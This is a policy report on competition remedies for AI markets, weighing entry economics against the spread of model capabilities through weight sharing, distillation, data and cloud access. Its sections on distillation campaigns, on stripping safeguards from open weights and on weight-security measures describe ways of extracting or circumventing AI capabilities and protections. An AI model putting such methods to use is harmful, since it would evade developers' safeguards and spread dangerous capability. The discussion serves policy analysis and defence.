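# Competition remedies for AI markets that do not spread model capabilities

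## Background: AI markets, competition remedies and model weights

A competition remedy is a measure that a court or public authority imposes on a firm to restore or protect competition. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have begun to consider such measures for artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies supply most of the computing power, many of the most capable models, and the phones and software through which people reach them. One possible remedy would oblige a leading developer to hand its models to rivals. Others would change, for example, the price of computing power or the terms of an app store, and leave the models with the companies that built them. The distinction matters because the most capable models can assist with serious harm as well as useful work, and because nobody can take a model back after others have copied it.

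### The layers of the industry

An AI product depends on a chain of suppliers, which analysts divide into layers in different ways. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, count five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, include data in the model layer and count four: chips, cloud, models and applications. Four layers are enough for thinking about remedies. In Narechania and Sitaraman's example, the ChatGPT application passes a user's question to the GPT-4 model, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure runs on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes.

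The chips that matter most are accelerators, specialised processors for training and running AI models, and most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs). The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts Nvidia's share of the GPUs used for AI at over 80%. Nvidia also owns CUDA, in effect the industry-standard software environment for programming such chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta design their own accelerators, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), but have typically offered them only through their own cloud services. A developer looking for an alternative to Nvidia may therefore end up renting accelerators from a company whose AI models compete with its own.

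Cloud providers rent out the machines in their data centres. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services had 31% of the world cloud market in early 2024, Microsoft Azure 24% and Google Cloud 11%. These shares cover all cloud services, so they are only a rough guide to who controls accelerators. Corrigan adds that the vast majority of commercial AI developers depend on at least one of the three companies.

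In the model layer, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, train general-purpose models. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Applications are the products people use, such as chatbots, coding tools and phone assistants. Entering the application layer looks easier, since a small firm can pay for access to another company's model. Reaching customers is harder because, as Corrigan points out, established technology companies own the main app stores, devices and office software.

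Several companies now work in most of these layers. Frost and colleagues found that large listed American AI firms operated in an average of two of the five layers in the early 2000s, and three to four by 2020–24. They place Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and Meta in most or all layers, along with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models but sell few chips or cloud services, although both are building capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

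| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | MAI | Windows, Office, Copilot |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon Web Services | Nova | Alexa |
| OpenAI | Mostly from suppliers | Mostly from other providers | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Mostly from suppliers | Mostly from other providers | Claude | Claude app, Claude Code |

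The last two rows show where the competition problem could arise. A cloud provider with its own model could charge a rival developer more for accelerators, or serve it last when they run short. This is called foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying them an input or a route to customers, or by giving them worse terms. Foreclosure reduces contestability, which is how realistically a new or smaller firm could enter a market and take customers from the leaders.

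Integration across layers does not prove foreclosure. Frost and colleagues observe that the giants currently compete fiercely with one another, and that owning several layers can lower costs and speed up innovation. They also cite researchers who warn that tighter control over complementary inputs may eventually keep new firms out. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, the competition scholars Stucke and Ezrachi argue that authorities should act early because keeping a market contestable is far easier than restoring contestability. Their evidence comes mainly from search, social networks and other older digital markets. Officials told them that agencies had missed the signs in those markets. It is still unclear whether AI will follow the same course.

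### Weights, training and access

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units connected to each other. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The finished weights make up the model, so whoever has a copy can run and alter it without the developer's help. Meta, for example, published the weights of Llama 4, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers.

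Training a model and running it have separate costs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Further training then adapts the model to particular uses. Inference, or running the model, happens every time somebody uses it. A single answer is cheap, but a popular service needs a great deal of computing power. Corrigan cites an estimate that OpenAI was spending about $700,000 a day to run ChatGPT in its early months. A rival that obtained a finished model would therefore save the cost of training but would still need accelerators to serve customers.

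Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines. A software company that builds on Anthropic's Claude sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receives text in return. Some developers also let customers adapt a hosted model with their own data, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. In both cases the host can refuse a request, close an account or fix a fault for all users at once.

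Hosted access can still pass on some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Competitors can use the same technique without permission. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot AI of extracting data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This kind of extraction requires a large number of the model's answers but not its weights.

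### Conduct and structural remedies

A conduct remedy sets rules for how a firm behaves. A non-discrimination rule, for instance, obliges a company to offer rivals the same price, quality and priority as other customers or its own business. A structural remedy changes what a firm owns or which businesses it may run, for example by requiring it to sell a division. A conduct remedy leaves the firm with the same reasons to favour itself, so somebody has to monitor it for years. A structural remedy removes the conflict of interest, but it loses any savings from running the businesses together and is difficult to undo.

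The US government's 1956 antitrust settlement with the telephone monopoly AT&T had elements of both. As Corrigan recounts, AT&T had to license all its patents, more than 7,800 of them, royalty-free and stay out of every industry other than telecommunications. Economists later found that the settlement raised follow-on innovation in other fields by 15%, and that small and medium-sized companies did much of the new patenting.

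This is a good precedent for opening up a dominant firm's technology, but an imperfect guide to AI models. Patents are public, so the settlement gave other firms permission to use inventions whose descriptions they could already read. An order to share weights would give them a working product that its developer had kept secret.

### Three legal routes

Antitrust cases are the oldest route. An authority, or in some countries a private party, must first show that a firm broke the law, typically by abusing a dominant position or unlawfully maintaining a monopoly. A court or the authority can then order a remedy, which must address the violation. In EU cases, the European Commission may impose a structural remedy only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the firm more. Antitrust cases allow remedies to fit the facts closely, but they can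 be slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court decided on remedies in September 2025. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that rules set in advance are likely to work better for AI than enforcement after the fact.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a set of such rules. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, such as an app store or search engine, that business users depend on to reach customers. The gatekeeper must then follow a list of duties, and the Commission does not have to prove harm in the individual case. Where a duty is open to interpretation, the Commission can issue a specification decision, a binding statement of how the gatekeeper must comply. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Seven companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta, were gatekeepers in May 2026, according to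 Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released third annual report*.

The DMA covers some parts of the AI market more clearly than others. Cloud computing is on the Act's list of services, and the Commission said in June 2026 that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should come under it (PYMNTS, *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation*, 2026). By October the Commission had a draft decision to designate both as gatekeepers in November (Stan, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, 2026). AI models have no category of their own on the list. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission could still treat AI services as virtual assistants, which are on the list, or create a new category.

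The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 created the United Kingdom's strategic market status regime. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates a company's position in one digital activity. If it finds substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, it can give the company strategic market status in that activity for five years. The CMA then writes requirements for that company alone, whereas the DMA applies largely the same list of duties to every gatekeeper. The CMA can also order wider changes, including structural ones, after a further investigation. The first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google.

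### The difficulty with compelled model sharing

Ordering a leading developer to share its model would be the most direct way to equip rivals. A firm that receives the weights can skip the most expensive stage of training and start by adapting the model for its own customers. Models with public weights have benefits that a competition authority would welcome. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, less wealthy developers can adapt them to minority languages or specialised tasks, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

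Publishing model weights is irreversible. Once weights are public, people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards against harmful requests. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined users can keep their own copies or find others. The developer cannot make anyone install a correction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading internationally, so a mistake by one country's authority would affect other countries. An authority can correct a badly set cloud price the following year, but it cannot withdraw public weights if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

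An authority could instead order a developer to license its weights to a few named rivals under strict security. That would be much safer than publication, but every additional holder is another target for theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The objection to sharing is weaker for a model that adds little to what anyone can already download, and strongest for frontier models, which rivals would most want.

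### The alternatives

The other remedies try to improve rivals' chances without requiring a developer to hand over its weights:

- Cloud providers could have to sell accelerator time to rival developers on the same terms as they give other customers or their own model teams.
- Regulators could make it cheaper to change cloud provider, for instance by limiting egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a provider's systems.
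- Structural separation would prevent one company from owning or running both a cloud business and a model developer.
- Data portability would let customers take their data, such as their history with an AI assistant, to another provider in usable form.
- A dominant search engine could have to share search data with competitors, including those that build AI assistants.
- Interoperability rules would oblige phone makers and messaging apps to let rival assistants work with their products through shared technical connections.
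- Developers that sell hosted access could have to offer equal terms to the businesses that build on their models, including businesses that compete with the developer's own applications.

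## Two tests for a remedy: whether rivals can enter, and what capability it passes on

The entry test is whether a remedy would bring in a firm that could not otherwise enter. The diffusion test is what capability the firms that benefit would hold afterwards, and whether anyone could take it back. It is named after capability diffusion, the spread of a frontier model's abilities to people or firms that did not have them. A remedy can pass one test and fail the other. Publishing a model's weights would help many firms enter, but nobody could recall the weights. A cap on egress fees passes on no capability, but it does nothing for a rival if potential customers never see its product.

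### Finding the bottleneck

An entrant may be short of computing power, data, distribution or capital. Usually one of these shortages holds it back more than the rest, and easing the others changes little. Corrigan's list of chokepoints is similar but has access to models instead of capital. Access to models matters most to application companies that build on somebody else's model.

An entrant needs computing power to train its model and to run it, and market conditions can be very different for the two. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025), an issue paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, reports that the large cloud providers appeared to win an even higher share of business from AI developers than from cloud customers in general. It also describes the industry as shifting from large-scale training towards running models (inference) and adapting existing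 ones (fine-tuning). Smaller cloud companies can serve that demand without giant data centres. An authority should therefore establish which kind of computing power rivals lack before it orders anyone to supply it.

Data is harder to assess because an entrant can often replace one kind with another. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) write in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* that smaller firms train on the answers of leading models because specialist training data can be prohibitively expensive. Records of how customers use a service are harder to replace, and Meyers and Bourreau count a user's own usage history among the potential chokepoints.

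Distribution is the bottleneck when an entrant has a good product but customers do not come across it, for instance because a phone opens its maker's assistant by default. A shortage of capital differs from the other three bottlenecks because a competition authority cannot order investors to fund an entrant. It is also often the result of another bottleneck, since investors will not fund a start-up, however good its model, if they expect a phone maker or cloud provider to shut it out.

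### The entry condition

A simple inequality helps to find which shortage matters. An entrant covers its costs when:

reachable customer share × market size × yearly margin per customer > yearly fixed cost

The reachable share is the fraction of customers that the entrant could realistically win, given default settings, existing contracts and the difficulty of switching. The margin is what a customer pays in a year minus the cost of serving that customer, including accelerator time. Fixed cost is what the entrant spends regardless of how many customers it has, mainly on training and research.

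The table's base case is an invented market of 100 million users, each of whom pays $240 a year and costs $140 to serve, leaving a margin of $100. An entrant with fixed costs of $1.5 billion a year needs 15% of these users to break even, because the margin on all 100 million would be $10 billion. The next three rows each change one feature of the base case, and the last row describes a smaller, specialised entrant.

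| Case | Users | Yearly margin per customer | Yearly fixed cost | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 100 million | $100 | $1.5 billion | 15% |
| Serving a customer costs $25 less | 100 million | $125 | $1.5 billion | 12% |
| Training and research cost a fifth less | 100 million | $100 | $1.2 billion | 12% |
| The entrant has to charge a fifth less than the leader | 100 million | $52 | $1.5 billion | 29% |
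| A specialist adapts an existing open model | 20 million | $100 | $0.2 billion | 10% |

To succeed, the entrant must be able to reach a larger share of users than the break-even share in the last column. Suppose default settings and office software contracts tie up 90% of users, leaving the entrant able to reach only 10%. Cheaper accelerators would lower its break-even share from 15% to 12%, but it would still fail because of limited distribution, which an authority that looked only at the price of computing power would miss. If the entrant could reach 14%, the same saving on accelerators would make entry viable.

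The terms of the inequality also affect each other. Sen and colleagues describe a market in which customers differ in how much they care about quality and each picks one model. A rival with a weaker model wins customers only if it charges less per unit of quality than the leader, so a model that is 80% as good must cost less than 80% of the leader's price. In the base case this caps the entrant's price at $192 and its margin at $52, which is why the break-even share nearly doubles in the fourth row. Real customers also choose by habit and convenience, so the exact figure matters less than the general result that an entrant with a weaker model needs far more customers to break even than one whose model matches the leader's.

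An entrant also needs money to cover its losses while it grows. If the base-case entrant wins 5% of users in its first year, 10% in its second and 15% in its third, it loses $1 billion in the first year and $500 million in the second, then breaks even in the third. By then it has spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money and repaid none of it, so they will fund it only if they expect its share to rise well beyond 15%.

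The leader will probably respond by cutting prices. If the margin across the market fell from $100 to $75, the entrant's break-even share would rise to 20%. Customers would gain from the lower price even if the entrant then gave up, although the leader could raise its price again later. If only 40% of customers are open to switching, the market has room for at most two such entrants.

### Ability and incentive to foreclose

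A bottleneck can exist without abuse. Accelerators may be scarce for everybody, including the cloud provider's own model team. In that case, a non-discrimination rule would only share out the shortage, and the cure would be more supply. Competition authorities usually ask whether the firm that controls an input has both the ability and the incentive to foreclose rivals.

A cloud provider has the ability to harm a developer only if the developer cannot move to another provider at a bearable cost and within a bearable time. Its incentive depends on what it would gain and lose. Suppose the base-case entrant has reached 15 million customers and rents all its accelerators from one cloud provider, which earns $400 million a year from the contract. The provider also sells its own assistant at a margin of $100 per customer. If it cuts the entrant off, it loses the $400 million and gains $100 for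 every customer who moves to its assistant, so it profits only if more than 4 million of the 15 million do, a little over a quarter. If more than 11 million chose ChatGPT instead, the provider would lose money.

A provider can be more tempted to offer a rival worse terms than to refuse access. If it raises the price or gives the rival's requests lower priority, it keeps much of its income while the rival's product becomes slower and more expensive. A useful rule therefore has to cover price, quality and priority. A provider may also accept a loss now to keep a rival from growing, so one year's profits can understate its incentive to restrict access.

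The large cloud providers are hard to place in this calculation because they have several roles. According to Meyers and Bourreau, they sell accelerator time to AI developers, distribute the developers' models, invest in the developers, compete with them and use AI in their own services. A stake in a developer gives a provider some influence over it and some reason to want it to succeed. In mid-2025 Meyers and Bourreau found limited evidence that the providers had unduly constrained developers' choices.

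A remedy is justified now if a firm has both the ability and the incentive to shut out rivals. If it has the ability but would currently lose money by using it, monitoring and a rule that takes effect when the firm's own AI business grows may be enough. If it lacks the ability, an order against it will not help rivals.

### What the recipient holds afterwards

The diffusion test concerns what the same remedy hands over. A remedy could pass on capability through five channels, and a useful question for each is what an authority could still withdraw if it changed its mind.

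| Channel | What the recipient gets | What can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | The whole model, to run and alter at will | Nothing with certainty; a contract can require deletion, but a hidden copy is easy to keep |
| Weights hosted in more places | Use of the model through a host; the weights themselves only if somebody steals them | The hosting, but not a stolen copy |
| Outputs usable for distillation | Answers that can train another model | Future access, but not answers already collected or models trained on them |
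| Training data | The data and whatever the recipient trains on it | Future deliveries; earlier ones only if the recipient deletes them |
| Computing power | Machine time to build or run a model | Future machine time, but not a finished model |

The last two channels, accelerator time and data, differ from the others. Accelerator time contains none of the leader's capability. A rival that rents it still has to find the data, researchers and methods to build a model, and the provider knows who the customer is. Data can improve a model in the subject it covers, so the risk depends on that subject. Sharing laboratory data about viruses would be riskier than sharing records of which search results people clicked, which are sensitive for privacy reasons but teach a model little about weapons.

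Withdrawal also has to be possible in practice. A contract may allow a cloud provider to end a rival's access with a month's notice, but by the time it wants to do so, millions of people may use the rival's product. Authorities should decide in advance who may suspend access, on what evidence, and what happens to ordinary customers.

### Copies of the weights and where they are kept

Little protection remains once a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, safeguards did little to impede the tests of recent open-weight models, which anyone can download.

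An order that keeps the weights private but spreads them across more hosts carries a different risk, which is theft. If each of five hosts independently had a 2% chance of losing the weights to a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%. A thief would also look for the weakest host, so a remedy that requires a model to be available through several clouds should set a security standard that even the least protected one must meet.

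Work on securing weights has focused on making theft slow, easy to detect and difficult for insiders. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy institute RAND, describes 38 distinct ways of attacking them and proposes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. One defence relies on the size of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, whereas an answer to a user is a few thousand bytes. If the system holding the weights can send out only 10 megabits per second, copying the whole model takes more than nine days. At a gigabit per second, it takes a little over two hours. Anthropic announced limits of this kind on outgoing traffic in 2025. Developers also restrict how many staff can reach the weights and require a second person's approval. Some accelerators can run a model in a protected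 mode intended to keep the cloud provider's employees from reading it.

None of these measures has a public record long enough to show how well it works against a determined state. No theft had been confirmed by the end of 2025, which is mildly reassuring, but a careful thief would keep a success secret. The cautious assumption for a remedy is that every extra copy adds some risk, which good security reduces but does not remove.

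### What distillation has passed on

There is much more evidence on distillation, though most of it comes from one company, Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them.

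| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, allegedly obtained conversations through resellers or their own proxy service.

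SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by an American think tank, treats Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations that cover different periods and have not been independently verified. The September counts call for the same caution, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its products. The US government supports Anthropic's general account. The NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies that together extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and conclude that distillation shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs.

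Sources disagree about how much ability the copies acquired. The American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. On this view, cutting off access would not slow the Chinese developers much. SCSP takes a middle position, arguing that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models does not show what narrowed it, since Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own.

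Developers now often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to hinder distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In experiments reported in *The Distillation Game* (2026), student models trained on such summaries from commercial frontier models still gained a meaningful part of those models' ability. Epoch AI argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that distillation mainly helps a developer with less computing power catch up, and that to overtake the leaders it would have to innovate faster than they do. Distillation therefore passes on capability, but more slowly and less completely than a copy of the weights would.

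Distillation is a safety problem because it passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. General reasoning seems to carry over, so filtering out questions about viruses would not prevent this.

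Restrictions on access have had some effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity ability from Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and to another American developer's leading model, which it judged to be less protected. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Extraction at this scale requires broad access, and a capability is only as well protected as the least protected comparable model that has it.

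Ordinary commercial access already supplies a great deal of material for distillation. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market whose operators sell access to Claude in China at 70% to 90% below official prices, to students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. The operators can also sell logs of customers' conversations to model developers. Uren expects American enforcement to have limited effect because the trade is so profitable. A remedy that gave verified rivals hosted access under contract would add little to this supply as long as the host could still investigate and ban suspicious accounts, but an order that removed that power would be much worse.

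Stopping distillation entirely could also leave users worse off. In the market that Sen and colleagues model, the copying firm enters only if its revenue (market size times share times price) covers the cost of the answers it buys for training. If a regulator can detect copying reliably, a large enough penalty always deters it, but the leader then faces less competition and can charge monopoly prices. The leader can also limit copying while preserving some competition by selling a cheaper, distilled version of its own model, if it can bring that version to market at low enough cost. The analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety risks, which would strengthen the case for the penalty.

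### How far open-weight models trail

A remedy spreads capabilities only if it gives the recipient something they could not already get. Much of what frontier models could do a few months ago is now free to download, so containment can at most prevent the spread of capabilities that closed models have and open-weight models still lack.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, estimated an average lag of four months from January to about May 2026.

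The lag in cybersecurity is longer. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in June 2026, was four months behind closed models on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated network. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the best closed American models. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an Epoch index. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap has begun to widen again.

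A lag of a few months can matter a great deal. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) showed that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

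Suppose an authority orders a developer to license a new model's weights to several rivals, and somebody leaks them two months after the model's release. Given how far open-weight models currently lag, the public would get the model's general ability about a month earlier, and its cyber ability four or five months earlier. The leak would do most harm soon after a large advance. It would do much less harm if the model were already a year old, because newer open-weight models would probably match it. An authority could still order weight sharing for models that open-weight releases have overtaken, but rivals would gain very little.

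This reasoning has limits. The lags are between public models, and developers may hold stronger unreleased ones, so an order that reached those could pass on much more. An average score can also hide a specific dangerous skill. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, and it did not expect those results to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large advances two closed models made in April 2026. The diffusion test should therefore use current measurements of the particular danger at issue, especially in biology.

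Containment delays the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it permanently while other companies publish models that are only months behind. Even so, a competition authority need not give up that delay if another remedy would let rivals enter just as well.

### Whether AI markets need remedies at all

Open-weight models also feature in the main argument against intervening. Meyers and Bourreau concluded in 2025 that the AI sector already looked competitive, because models were growing in number and variety, innovations were frequent, and many kinds of developer could raise money. Entry was getting cheaper because a company could adapt an open model instead of building its own, as the specialist in the last row of the entry table does. They judged that the large cloud providers' influence had been positive on balance so far. Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators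 gave the project support or input, though the paper presents the authors' personal views.

Later events have strengthened their point about models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a technology industry newsletter, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. Some people in the industry now fear that models will become interchangeable and cheap, which would hurt the leading companies' profits.

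Corrigan replies that the large technology companies have the means and the motivation to stifle competition through computing power, data, models and distribution. He worries that the market's structure is beginning to solidify and that waiting would let them extend their power. He answers the observation that products are plentiful by arguing that a dominant firm can be inventive and still keep useful inventions from the public. The 1956 settlement revealed that AT&T had invented the answering machine, fibre-optic cable and the speakerphone and had held them back for fear of damaging its own business. Yet Corrigan accepts that competition can go too far. Economists have found that it raises innovation up to a point, after which thinner profits and easier copying reduce it.

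The two sides are partly talking about different layers. A large choice of models is weak evidence that their developers can get accelerators on fair terms or reach people through their phones. Open-weight models still need hardware to run on, and many will run on the same few clouds. Meyers and Bourreau did not examine applications and devices in detail, and they allow for intervention against specific, well-evidenced problems. Cheap models make entry easier for a company that only wants to build an application, but they may make it harder for a developer that wants to build its own model, because they reduce the margin in the entry condition and so raise the share the developer needs.

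The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing, and the diffusion test can help with it. Acting early on uncertain evidence is easier to defend when the authority can undo the action, as with a price rule. Compelled weight sharing cannot be undone, so it would need much stronger evidence, and by the time the authority had that evidence, open-weight models might have caught up with the model in question.

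The case for leaving the market alone also depends on companies that American and European authorities do not control. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who could stop publishing their weights by choice or because their government stops them. If distillation contributes as much to these models as the American agencies believe, successful enforcement against it would weaken them. An authority that declines to act because open-weight models keep the market competitive should repeat the entry test if the Chinese developers stop publishing weights or enforcement weakens their models.

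## Access to computing power and equal treatment by cloud providers

A non-discrimination rule for cloud providers would protect developers when they rent accelerators from companies with competing models. Legislators have written such rules for other industries. The US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge reasonable prices and banned discriminatory practices, and the Communications Act of 1934 did much the same for telephone companies. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, extends the approach to cloud computing and includes a sample federal bill.

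### Which companies the rule covers

The sample bill applies to companies of any size that sell infrastructure as a cloud service (servers, storage and networks) or a platform on which customers run their own software. Ramzanali argues that small businesses hardly take part in this market and that new entrants should meet the same standards. Yet the paper also reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centres, which is a reason to single them out. A small cloud company can rarely shut anyone out of the market, because its customers can leave, and the bill would take away the volume discounts it might use to attract its first big customer. An authority could instead limit the rule to providers that control a large share of the accelerators for rent in its territory and also develop models or own part of a developer.

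The bill also leaves out private clouds, meaning computers that a company keeps for its own use. Ramzanali accepts that developers such as Meta, which builds data centres for itself, would stay outside the rule. This does little harm if the company has never rented out accelerators. It matters more if the company is also a cloud provider, because it could put its newest accelerators in a "private" data centre for its own model team and rent out only the older ones. A court might find that the bill does not cover machines that were never offered to customers. Counting every accelerator that the provider and its affiliates operate would close this gap.

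### What the provider has to make equal

The bill prohibits providers from discriminating in access, price or quality of service. It does not define "quality of service", although for a model developer the term includes several things that matter as much as price.

| Term | How a provider could disadvantage a rival | What an auditor could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Only favoured customers get discounts or credits | Price per accelerator-hour after all discounts |
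| Chip generation | Its own AI team gets new chips months earlier | Delivery dates and quantities for each generation |
| Queue position | The rival's jobs wait, or stop when others need the machines | Waiting times and interruptions |
| Reserved capacity | The rival gets machines scattered over several sites | Largest connected cluster on offer, and for how long |
| Support | Engineers repair the rival's machines last | Repair times and support staff per customer |

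The rules on reserved capacity need the most careful wording. Training spreads one calculation over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, so 10,000 accelerators on one fast network are worth far more to a developer than 10,000 split among five cities.

A cloud provider that hosts a rival can also see how many accelerators the rival uses, and so guess when the rival is training its next model. The bill prohibits providers from using such non-public information for anything except running and improving their cloud services.

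The bill goes beyond equal treatment on price by banning volume discounts, discounts for committed spending, and free cloud credits. Ramzanali objects that such discounts and credits create private, customised prices that outsiders cannot compare. A ban is easy to check, but start-ups rely on credits in their early years, and long commitments help providers finance new data centres. A published discount schedule, open to any customer that makes the same commitment, would keep most of these benefits. The authority would have to ensure that the top tier is not so large that only one customer qualifies.

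### The comparator

Equal treatment must be judged against how a provider treats its other customers or its own AI division. Contracts with other customers are easier to inspect. However, a provider that treats every outside developer equally badly would pass a comparison with other customers, so the sample bill also covers users that the provider owns, invests in or has a partnership with.

The bill protects "similarly situated" users without defining the term. The provider's own AI division is usually among its largest customers, so if size alone can make customers different, no rival will ever be similarly situated. A better test is whether an independent customer would get the same terms as the division if it asked for the same quantity, for the same period and with the same notice. The provider could then justify a difference in terms only by showing that one customer costs more to serve.

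Comparing the prices rivals pay with those the AI division pays can also miss harm to rivals, because the division pays its own parent company. The base-case entrant in the entry calculation earns $240 a year from each customer and spends $140 on serving them. Suppose the $140 buys 35 accelerator-hours at $4 each, and each hour costs the provider $2. If the provider raises its price to $6 for everybody, the entrant's cost per customer rises to $210. Its margin falls from $100 to $30, and its break-even share of the market rises from 15% to 50%. The accounts of the provider's own assistant show the same fall in margin, but the extra money goes to another part of the company, which still spends $70 on serving each customer.

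A margin test can detect this by checking whether the provider's assistant would cover its costs if it paid what rivals pay. With 40 million customers, a margin of $30 per customer brings in $1.2 billion, less than the fixed costs of $1.5 billion, so the assistant fails. At the original price it would bring in $4 billion and pass. The test should use several years of accounts, since AI developers often lose money on purpose while they grow.

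Ramzanali notes that Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which made Amazon Web Services its primary cloud provider. Under the bill, Amazon would have to give comparable developers the terms that Anthropic gets. That would stop a provider from favouring a developer it partly owns, but it would also make such partnerships less attractive, and they have helped Anthropic compete with larger companies.

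### Allowed reasons for refusal

Ramzanali describes the duty as protecting customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", but the sample bill contains no list of permitted refusals. It only requires providers to publish their policies on denying service. A rival with a rejected application would have to argue about what is reasonable, while the provider kept the machines. A closed list would be safer for both sides. It could allow refusal when:

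- the customer has not paid or cannot show that it is able to pay
- the provider cannot verify the customer's identity, or sanctions or export controls forbid the sale
- the provider has evidence that the customer is using the machines for a cyberattack or another crime
- the customer plans a training run above a set size and has not met the safety conditions that a public authority attaches to such runs.

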